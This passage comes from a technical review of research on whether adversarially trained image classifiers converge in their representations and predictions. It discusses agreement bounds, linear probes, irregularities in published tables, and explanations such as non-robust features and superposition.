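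The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two networks never give any probability to the same class. The study averages the divergence over all inputs and reverses the scale, so a higher score means more similar predictions.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose one network gives a photograph a 51% probability of being a husky and 49% of being a malamute, and another network gives the reverse. They predict different classes, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If one network gives the husky 95% and the other gives it 55%, with the rest on the malamute, they predict the same class, but the divergence is 0.17.

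On ordinary images, the networks' average agreement fell as ε rose. The divergence between their predicted probabilities didn't show convergence either, and scores varied more between pairs of networks. On inverted images from ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10, both agreement and the similarity of the probabilities increased with ε, but the networks still differed in absolute terms.

The fall in agreement counts against the modified hypothesis only if the hypothesis also covers predictions. Jones and colleagues stated it for learned features and representations. But the title of their paper, *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, suggests a broader claim, and Klabunde and colleagues took it to mean that one robust network could mimic the behaviour of any other.

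### How much agreement is possible?

Robust networks are less accurate, and accuracy limits how much two networks can agree. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the limits. If two networks have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, their agreement can't exceed

$$A_{\max} = 1 - |a_1 - a_2|$$

because the better network must be right on at least that many inputs where the other is wrong. It also can't fall below

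$$A_{\min} = \max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

because their correct answers have to overlap if the two accuracies add up to more than 100%.

Neither extreme is likely, so it helps to have reference points in between. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derive two. In one, the networks' errors are independent. With $C$ classes, the networks then agree when both are right and, rarely, when both happen to pick the same wrong class:

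$$A_{\text{ind}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{C-1}$$

In the other, the weaker network is a copy of the stronger one, except that its answers change at random to a different class, with the probability set to match the weaker network's accuracy.

Of the seven architectures, ResNet-18 is the least accurate on ImageNet1k and Wide ResNet-50-4, the wider of the two enlarged ResNet-50s, is the most accurate, at both ε = 0 and ε = 3. The limits for this pair are as follows.

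| | ε = 0 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-18 | 69.80% | 53.11% |
| Accuracy of Wide ResNet-50-4 | 77.91% | 69.67% |
| Highest possible agreement | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Agreement if one is a noisy copy of the other | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Agreement if errors are independent | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Lowest possible agreement | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Every row falls, so we should expect this pair to agree less at an ε of 3 even if robustness has no other effect on their predictions. The ceiling falls because the accuracy gap grows from 8 points to 17. The figure for independent errors falls further because both networks make more mistakes.

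Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the ceiling on agreement forced the observed agreement down, and found that it didn't, because the observed agreement was well below the ceiling. They acknowledge that agreement increases with robustness when measured relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values. They give this little weight because the lowest value is implausible. Reaching it would require the two networks' correct answers to overlap as little as possible and the networks to never make the same mistake.

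Agreement can fall even as it moves closer to the highest possible value, relative to the lowest. As a made-up example, suppose the pair in the table agreed on 75% of photographs at an ε of 0 and on 65% at an ε of 3. Agreement would then go from 62% to 70% of the way between the lowest and highest possible values. The objection about the lowest value doesn't change much here, since the position still rises, from 55% to 60%, if the scale starts at the agreement expected from independent errors.

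Independent errors are also an unrealistic baseline, because some photographs are hard for every network, and two networks with nothing else in common would still tend to fail on the same ones. The right baseline is unknown, but it almost certainly falls as accuracy does. The earlier study by Klabunde and Lemmerich also suggests this. They trained 50 copies of each of two network designs to classify the nodes of graphs, such as products linked by joint purchases, and found that disagreement and error rates were highly correlated. In one set of networks with about 81% accuracy, two copies gave different answers for 5% of the nodes that one of them had classified correctly, but for 33% of those it had got wrong. If both rates stayed the same while accuracy fell to 60%, total disagreement would rise from about 10% to 16%, even though the networks would be no less alike on either group of nodes.

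Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects agreement for chance, doesn't fully remove the problem. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, consider its use for checking whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images. They show that a difference $d$ in accuracy limits kappa to

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

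For ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-50-4, kappa can be at most 0.84 at ε = 0 and 0.68 at ε = 3. It could therefore be lower at ε = 3 just because the two models' accuracies differ more there.

Someone who replaces one robust network with another cares about raw agreement, because it shows what share of photographs will change predicted class. The relative reading is better for finding out whether robustness pushes networks toward the same solution, since the loss of accuracy also affects raw agreement. The relative reading shows some convergence, but robust networks still agree far less than their accuracies allow, so neither reading supports the claim that they make nearly the same predictions.

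### Searching for the source of the disagreement

On ImageNet1k, robust networks' representations became more alike while their predictions agreed less. Two networks could represent most photographs almost identically but represent the ones they disagree on quite differently, and an average over all photographs might not show this.

Klabunde and colleagues tested this with the ImageNet1k networks at an ε of 3. For each pair, they split the photographs by whether the two networks assigned them the same class, and computed similarity within each group. The three global measures were higher for the photographs the networks disagreed on. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower for those photographs, by less than one of the ten neighbours at the median. Klabunde and colleagues concluded that differences in representation are too small to explain the disagreement, and left the higher global scores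 as an open question.

Sample size might explain a little of that puzzle. CKA's upward bias grows as the number of inputs shrinks, so it raises the smaller group's score more. If the networks agree on more than half of the photographs, the smaller group is the photographs they disagree on.

The conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the test rules out large local differences in representation but not small ones that change the predicted class. Photographs that two networks disagree on are probably the ones closest to a boundary between classes, such as a dog that could pass for a husky or a malamute. A small difference in representation is enough to change the class of such a photograph, while one deep inside the husky cluster can move much further without changing class. Small differences that occur everywhere but matter only near the boundaries would therefore produce equal similarity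 in the two groups.

### Retraining the final layer

Klabunde and colleagues suspected that the final classifier, the only part of the network after the penultimate layer, had stopped training too early. Raghu and others had found that layers nearer the input settle earlier in training. If so, the classifiers of two robust networks receive similar activations only late in training and have little time left to reach similar weights.

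They tested this on the ImageNet1k networks at an ε of 3.

1. Remove the final layer and freeze the rest of the network.
2. Add a new linear layer with random weights, called a probe.
3. Train the probe on ordinary ImageNet1k photographs for 30 passes through the data.
4. Compare the predictions of the probes from different networks on ordinary photographs.

The networks with probes agreed with each other more than either the original robust networks or the standard ones did. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose probe performed poorly. One would expect less agreement from the networks with probes, because they were less accurate than the originals and lost some robustness.

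The penultimate layers of robust networks therefore contain the information different classifiers need to reach largely the same answers, although the original classifiers didn't use it that way. This helps anyone who wants to transfer an explanation from one robust network to another, because the final linear layer is a table of weights that is much easier to examine afresh, or to replace, than all the layers before it.

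It's harder to say why the probes agree more. The original classifiers may have had too little training, but they also learned from adversarial examples, whereas the probes learned from ordinary photographs. A classifier that has to withstand attacks may need to place its boundaries differently, in a way that depends on the architecture. One could separate the two explanations by training new probes on adversarial examples. If those also agreed more than the original classifiers, too little training would be the more likely cause.

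The disagreement may appear in the final classifier but still come partly from small differences in the representations. A new linear probe tends to learn first from the directions with the most variance, which are also the ones that networks share most. The original classifiers had much longer to learn from directions with little variance, which help accuracy but may differ between networks. Probes that rely mainly on the shared directions would therefore be less accurate but agree more, as Klabunde and colleagues found.

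The gain may have nothing to do with robustness. The published comparison sets robust networks with probes against standard networks with their original classifiers, and training identical probes in the same way on standard networks might also make those networks agree more. The study by Qian and colleagues helps address this because it fitted new linear classifiers to both standard and robust networks. Its main subject was whether networks and monkey brains make decisions about images in the same way, and it didn't set out to test the modified hypothesis.

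Qian and colleagues ran 3,200 images of eight kinds of objects, such as boats, chairs and faces, through each network and compared the networks in pairs.

1. Record the penultimate layer's activations and reduce them to their 25 largest principal components.
2. For two kinds of objects, find the direction that best separates them.
3. Place every image along that direction. Its position, the decision variable, shows how strongly the network leans toward one kind or the other.
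4. Among images of the same kind, correlate the positions in one network with those in the other.
5. Repeat for every two kinds and average the correlations, with a correction for noise.

Because of step 4, two networks that both distinguish boats from chairs get a high score only if they also represent the same boats as most similar to chairs. Nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with different architectures had an average correlation of 0.69. Brain recordings from two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57, and standard networks had about the same. The new classifiers alone therefore don't explain the robust networks' high score.

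This supports the conclusion that robust networks share information that a classifier could use to make the same decisions. But it has similar limits to the probes. Keeping only 25 components leaves out small directions by design, and telling boats from chairs is much easier than telling dog breeds apart. Qian and colleagues also attribute the high scores to networks with similar adversarial training procedures, which fits the earlier evidence that training methods matter.

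Their robust networks resembled one another but were substantially less similar to standard networks, contrary to what Jones and colleagues had found with inverted images. The robust networks were also no closer to the monkeys' brains than standard networks were, with average correlations of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively.

### How comparable were the networks?

In the 2025 study's tables for ImageNet1k, DenseNet-161 is missing at an ε of 0.25 and 0.5, and ResNeXt-50 is missing at 0.25. This leaves ten pairs of networks at 0.25 and fifteen at 0.5, instead of 21, and changes which kinds of pairs make up the average. Five of the seven architectures are ResNets or close relatives, and pairs within this group account for 10 of the 21 pairs in the full set but 10 of the 15 at an ε of 0.5. Qian and colleagues found that standard networks from the same family resemble each other more, so the missing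 networks may have made similarity look too high at the intermediate values of ε.

Two other ImageNet1k networks seem to have trained badly. A larger ε normally lowers accuracy, but ResNeXt-50 has an accuracy of 59.7% at an ε of 0.5 and 72.5% at an ε of 1, and DenseNet-161 has 60.1% at an ε of 1 and 66.1% at an ε of 3. The DenseNet-161 trained at an ε of 1 classified only 13.3% of photographs correctly under attack, so it hardly counts as robust. These problems don't affect the networks at an ε of 0 or 3, where all seven architectures are present and none has an irregular accuracy on ordinary photographs. A comparison between those two settings is therefore more reliable than the shape of the trend between them.

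The problems are more serious on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of standard networks ranged from 81% for ResNeXt-50 to 94% for DenseNet-161, and the largest networks were among the worst. Klabunde and colleagues had trained them with nearly the same settings as the ImageNet networks, and those settings may not suit such small images. MadryLab, the research group whose software they used for inversion, has published a standard ResNet-50 that reaches 95.3% and a version with an ε of 1 that reaches 81.6%. The corresponding networks in the 2025 study reach 90.0% and 71.3%.

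The ResNet-18 row of the CIFAR-10 table may also be in the wrong order. As ε rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, the accuracy of DenseNet-161 falls from 91.9% to 88.3% to 83.6%, while its accuracy under attack rises from 29% to 44% to 48%. The corresponding figures for ResNet-18 are 81.9%, 90.3% and 86.1%, and under attack 49%, 27% and 42%. If these figures really belong to ε values of 1, 0.25 and 0.5, in that order, ResNet-18 follows almost the same pattern as DenseNet-161. Any mistake may be confined to the table, but if the comparisons used the same labels, 6 of the 21 pairs at each of these settings matched networks with different ε, which could hide a trend.

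The missing trend on CIFAR-10 is therefore weaker evidence against the modified hypothesis than it first appears. Unevenly trained networks could have low similarity at every ε for reasons unrelated to robustness. The flat CKA scores that Nanda and colleagues found on the same dataset are better evidence, though they come from one architecture.

The tables also make it hard to tell how robust the networks are, because they give the attack size only for the standard networks. On ImageNet1k, six of the seven networks with an ε of 3 lose between 3.3 and 3.5 points of accuracy under attack, but Wide ResNet-50-4 loses 24.5. MadryLab's ResNet-50 with the same ε loses 3.5 points to an attack of size 0.5 and 22.7 to an attack of size 3. Wide ResNet-50-4 most likely lost more because the attack on it was much stronger, not because the network is unusually weak.

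The three steps that Klabunde and colleagues describe may have changed the seeds very little, which raises a further doubt about the inverted images. But agreement on these images rose with ε, so the search must have had a real effect. If it had barely changed the activations, networks would have classified the images much like ordinary photographs, and agreement should have fallen as ε increased. Still, the scores may not be directly comparable with those from 2022.

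No known study from 2026 repeats these comparisons or replies to them directly. The closest is *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026), a small study of how a given ε affects a network. Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits. Three had standard training, and the others were trained with one of three attacks at one of five strengths. Ismalej and colleagues measured how far an attack moves an image in a network's penultimate layer, but not how similar one network's representations are to another's.

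They found that the three kinds of training ranked in opposite orders on the usual score and on how much the representations moved. Networks trained against one of the attacks lost the least accuracy under that attack, so they were the most robust by the usual score, but their representations moved the most on average across all three attacks. At the highest strength, only 30% of attacked images still had their original among their ten nearest neighbours.

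Attacks with the same nominal ε weren't equally strong. One lowered a standard network's accuracy by 23 points and another by 5.5. The networks that looked most robust had faced the weakest attack. All the networks were tiny and the attacks took a single step, so these results are weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers. But in any study that sorts networks by ε, including the 2025 one, two networks with the same ε may not be equally robust.

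### What does the constraint cost?

An ε of 3 allows only slight visible changes to an image, but training at that level substantially reduces accuracy. In the 2025 study, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 75.8% with standard training to 62.8% at an ε of 3, which increases its error rate by more than half. Wide ResNet-50-4 loses about 8 percentage points, and ResNet-18 and VGG-16 lose about 17 each. MadryLab's ResNet-50 loses 18 points.

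This affects how useful the convergence on ImageNet1k is. The modified hypothesis would be most useful if sufficiently constrained networks still performed the task about as well as before. A robust network that no longer distinguishes some breeds of dog solves a simpler problem, and two such networks may have similar representations partly because both have lost those distinctions. Klabunde and colleagues note that CKA seems likely to keep rising beyond an ε of 3, so extremely robust networks might let researchers study the whole class of networks at once. They doubt this would be worthwhile, because such networks would be even less accurate and might no longer be comparable to the ones people use.

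Accuracy falls much less at smaller values of ε. ResNet-50 loses 1.7 points at an ε of 0.25 and 2.6 at 0.5. If networks were already clearly more alike at these values, robust training would be a way to make them so with little loss of accuracy. But the ImageNet1k comparison lacks networks at these two values.

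## Why would robustness make networks more alike?

Researchers train each robust network separately, so any convergence has to come from what adversarial training does to each network by itself. It may remove features that standard networks are free to choose among, or change how networks store their features. Robust networks may also look alike simply because they are less accurate or because they were trained against the same kind of attack.

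### Fewer usable features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that really do predict the class but are fragile. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

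$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if some correlation remains after the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. If the worst change lowers the correlation by 0.2, a correlation of 0.3 remains and the feature is robust. If the worst change lowers it by 0.8, the correlation becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class.

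Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful. Adversarial training also discourages non-robust features, which leaves fewer for networks to learn. For example, if two networks each learn 5 features drawn at random from 20 equally useful ones, they will have 1.25 in common on average. If adversarial training rules out 14 of the 20, they will have about 4.2 in common. Real networks don't learn features at random, but Klabunde and colleagues similarly describe the effect as a constraint on the space of potentially good models.

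Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features are useful by training networks on images with misleading labels.

1. Take a training image and choose a new class for it.
2. Change the image slightly, so that a standard network assigns it to the new class.
3. Label it with the new class. A person now sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network in the ordinary way on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

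With new classes chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. Random labels make the visible content almost useless for predicting the label, though Gabriel Goh later found that it still carries a little usable information. In a stricter version, all images from a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify the test images. The networks still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet, which they could only have done with non-robust features.

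Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse. They inverted images through a robust network, much as Jones and colleagues did later, to get training images that contained mainly the features this network used. A new network trained on these "robustified" images without any attacks was accurate and fairly robust on the original test images. A network trained on images inverted through a standard network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture. This is good evidence that robustness depends on which features a network learns, and that different architectures can learn the same robust features.

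It does not show that the networks would learn the same features on their own. Enough features could still survive adversarial training for networks to learn different ones. The explanation also fits poorly with the modest similarity between ResNet-18 networks made about equally robust by TRADES, MART and the original method.

### What does theory predict?

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on features, while Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a prior on representations. Engstrom's group had found that images with similar activations in a robust network also tend to look similar to people. If all robust networks must reflect roughly the same visual similarities, there are fewer ways for their representations to differ.

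Ilyas and colleagues analysed the effect of such a prior in a simple mathematical model. Two classes of points are centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$. The best classifier weights the input by $\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu$. It therefore relies heavily on directions with little variance, where a small difference is strong evidence for one class. An attacker can exploit these directions with a small change to the input.

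Robust training learns the same centres but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ tends to shrink as $\epsilon$ grows. The result holds for $\epsilon$ up to some limit. Take $\lambda = 1$ and two directions with variances of 0.01 and 4. Robust training treats them as if they had variances of about 1.11 and 5.83. If the classes are equally far apart in both directions, a standard classifier gives the first direction 400 times the weight of the second, and a robust classifier only about five times. Robust training thus pulls the classifier's sense of distance toward Euclidean distance, the measure that limits the attack.

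This doesn't explain why robust training would make representations more alike, because standard training also has a single best solution in this model. Two standard classifiers would also converge with enough data. But with limited data, robust training could make the classifiers more alike. Suppose two classifiers estimate the small variance as 0.01 and 0.02. After standard training, their weights for that direction differ by a factor of two. After robust training, the variances become about 1.11 and 1.15, and the weights differ by only 4%. This effect depends on the type of attack, which would help explain why networks trained to resist the same or related changes are most alike. However, the model is a linear classifier with no hidden layers, so it is only weak evidence about deep networks.

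Shared invariances wouldn't guarantee similar geometry either. Two networks could each give identical activations to both images in exactly the same pairs, yet have low CKA because one representation was a heavily bent and stretched version of the other.

### Why do adversarial examples transfer?

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to standard networks learning similar non-robust features. They trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a standard ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. But the idea that standard networks share so many non-robust features is hard to reconcile with Jones and colleagues' finding that they are so dissimilar on inverted images.

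Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest an answer. Springer and Kenyon went on to co-author the 2022 study. They distinguish three types of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to large, recognizable patterns, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
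- Type C features are non-robust and respond to accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

Springer and colleagues call Type B features entangled with robust ones because the small pattern appears with the large one. A dog has many small parts that predict "dog" about equally well, so one standard network may rely on the nose and another on the fur. The features they use overlap enough for some adversarial examples to transfer, but not enough to make the networks highly similar. A robust network has to rely on the larger pattern, and there are fewer of those available.

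To check whether Type B features exist, networks were trained on mislabelled images, which teach only non-robust features, and tested on robustified images. If all non-robust features were Type C, these networks should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they were right 21% to 23% of the time on images made with robust networks. With the stricter labels, which make visible content misleading, the range was 11% to 14%. On the nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%, the corresponding ranges were 24% to 31% and 22% to 24%. So Type B features exist, but these figures don't show how much of a standard network's vulnerability comes from them.

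Entanglement also explains the asymmetry between robust and standard networks. An image inverted through a robust network contains the large pattern and therefore many of its small parts, probably including the ones a standard network relies on. An image inverted through a standard network may contain only the texture of a nose, which won't activate a robust network that detects whole dogs. So a standard network can recognize images inverted through a robust network without using the same features.

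Springer and colleagues made sets of test images, each using a network with a given ε. They then measured how often a standard network and a robust one (ε = 1/2) classified the images correctly.

| ε of the network that made the images | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust network | 9.9% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
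| Nine-class ImageNet, standard network | 51.9% | 76.3% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 47.2% |
| Nine-class ImageNet, robust network | 44.1% | 46.1% | 49.0% | 51.7% | 56.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust network is at chance on the standard network's images, while the standard network gets 69.2% on images made at an ε of 1/2. On the nine-class ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 44.1% and 54.6%, so the asymmetry is much weaker. The robust ImageNet network also does slightly worse than the standard one on images made at its own ε, whereas one would expect it to do better if robust networks mainly shared features with each other. The ImageNet networks were smaller, so the dataset may not be the only reason the results differ from those on CIFAR-10.

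The standard CIFAR-10 network did best on images made with a barely robust network (ε = 1/32). At higher ε, the images look more like the target to a person, but the standard network's accuracy on them falls. Being easy for people to recognize therefore can't be the whole reason robust networks' images transfer.

Adversarial examples showed a similar pattern. Those made on slightly robust networks fooled standard networks of other architectures more often than those made on standard networks did. The gain was small when any wrong answer counted as a success, but very large when the attacked network had to give one particular wrong answer, which examples from standard networks rarely achieved. An ε of about 1/16 worked best, which on a CIFAR-10 image is less than a third of a brightness step per color value.

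This is further evidence that slightly robust networks rely on features that standard networks share. Springer and colleagues conclude that slight robustness may make a network's features much more universal with little loss of accuracy. But the benefit faded at higher ε, so overlap with standard networks doesn't simply grow with robustness, as the 2022 study had suggested. They suspect that stronger adversarial training also discards useful features that standard networks rely on.

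### Less superposition

A layer with 512 neurons has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than that, in directions that overlap. A standard ResNet-18, for example, has to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart with a penultimate layer of 512 neurons. If feature $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and $h$ is the layer's list of activations, then reading off feature $j$ gives

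$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary photographs because few features are active at once, and a network can remove small amounts of interference with a threshold. For example, if 50 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1 and two of them are active at full strength, they add 0.2, which a threshold of 0.3 removes. But if all 50 are active at a strength of 0.1, they add 0.5, and the network detects feature $j$ even when it is absent.

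Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They trained tiny networks to store up to 100 features in 20 neurons. The more features these networks stored per neuron, the easier they were to attack. Adversarial training reduced both the number of features stored and the vulnerability to attack. In one comparison, a standard network had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

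Their evidence from ImageNet is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Other changes in the activations, such as a loss of fine detail, could also make them easier to reconstruct.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show how superposition could affect similarity scores. Two networks may store the same features in different overlapping arrangements, and CKA then compares the arrangements along with the features. If both networks store the same $n$ features in $m$ neurons through independent random weights drawn from a normal distribution, their expected CKA is roughly

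$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With 500 neurons, the similarity score is 0.20 for 2,000 features and 0.33 for 1,000, even though the networks share every feature in both cases. In simulations, networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than more compressed networks that shared all of them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) likewise reports that similarity between vision networks typically increases when the comparison uses features recovered by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

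If adversarial training reduces superposition, CKA could rise without the networks sharing any more features than before. The increase would then be partly an artifact of measurement, and the gap between robust and standard networks should shrink once researchers compare recovered features.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Standard ResNet-18 networks already had a CKA of 0.97 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so their arrangements can't be independent. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that the data partly determine the arrangement. In standard vision transformers trained from different seeds, the patterns of overlap between class directions in the final classifier had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together.

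Compressing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions instead of ten raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.99, but similar compression on TinyImageNet lowered it from 0.99 to 0.90. More superposition can therefore make networks more or less alike, depending on how tightly the data constrain them. In simplified networks, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. They leave the effect of adversarial training on these arrangements to future work.

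Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in a network from how evenly activity was spread across the units of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training lowered this number when the task was hard or the network narrow, by up to 60% on ten-class problems. It raised the number when the task was easy or the network wide, up to doubling it on two-class problems. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

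Robust ResNet-18 networks shared far more invariances than standard ones in their deep layers, also on CIFAR-10. Less superposition can't explain that if the number of features in those layers went up. The explanation might still work for ImageNet, a much harder task. In that case, similarity on ordinary photographs should rise with robustness on ImageNet1k but not on CIFAR-10, which is roughly what Klabunde and colleagues found. This is speculative, because Bereska and colleagues didn't study ImageNet and their feature count depends on the quality of the autoencoder. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), superposition is linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but its role in deep networks generally is unresolved.

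### Lower accuracy and shared training

Robust ImageNet networks may look alike partly because they have lost the same distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, just as two photographs look more alike when both are blurred. This explanation is close to the idea that adversarial training leaves fewer usable features, but it is less encouraging. If it is right, studying a robust network would reveal little about how a more accurate one tells the breeds apart.

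Theory gives some support to the idea that robust networks are more alike because they are less accurate. In the two-cloud model, robust training makes the classifier rely less on directions that help it classify correctly. But lower accuracy doesn't have to make networks alike, since two poor networks can fail in different ways. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training finds an accurate solution that isn't robust. Robustness therefore doesn't always require lower accuracy, and lower accuracy couldn't explain similarity between networks on such a task.

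Identical training could also make networks alike. Many of the ImageNet networks came from one collection, but its standard networks shared the same optimizer settings, so those settings can't explain why the robust ones are more alike. Only the robust networks share the adversarial part of the training, including the type of attack, its strength and the loss. Each of these could favour particular features.

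Three comparisons would help separate these explanations. The table shows how alike the networks in each should be if only one explanation were correct.

| Networks to compare | Fewer usable features | Lower accuracy | Same adversarial procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the ordinary way on robustified images | More alike than standard networks | More alike only if accuracy falls | No more alike than standard networks |
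| Standard, but limited to the accuracy of robust networks | No more alike than other standard networks | As alike as robust networks | No more alike than other standard networks |
| Equally robust and accurate, but trained against attacks in different ways | As alike as networks trained in the same way | As alike as networks trained in the same way | Less alike than networks trained in the same way |

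Training on the robustified images is the most useful test because it produces robustness without any attacks. Each network would need images made with a different robust network, since otherwise both could inherit their features from the same source. To limit accuracy in the second comparison, researchers could use less training data or stop training early, and they should try both because each may affect similarity differently.

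The experiment with TRADES and MART comes close to the third comparison and suggests that the adversarial procedure accounts for part of the similarity, at least for ResNet-18.
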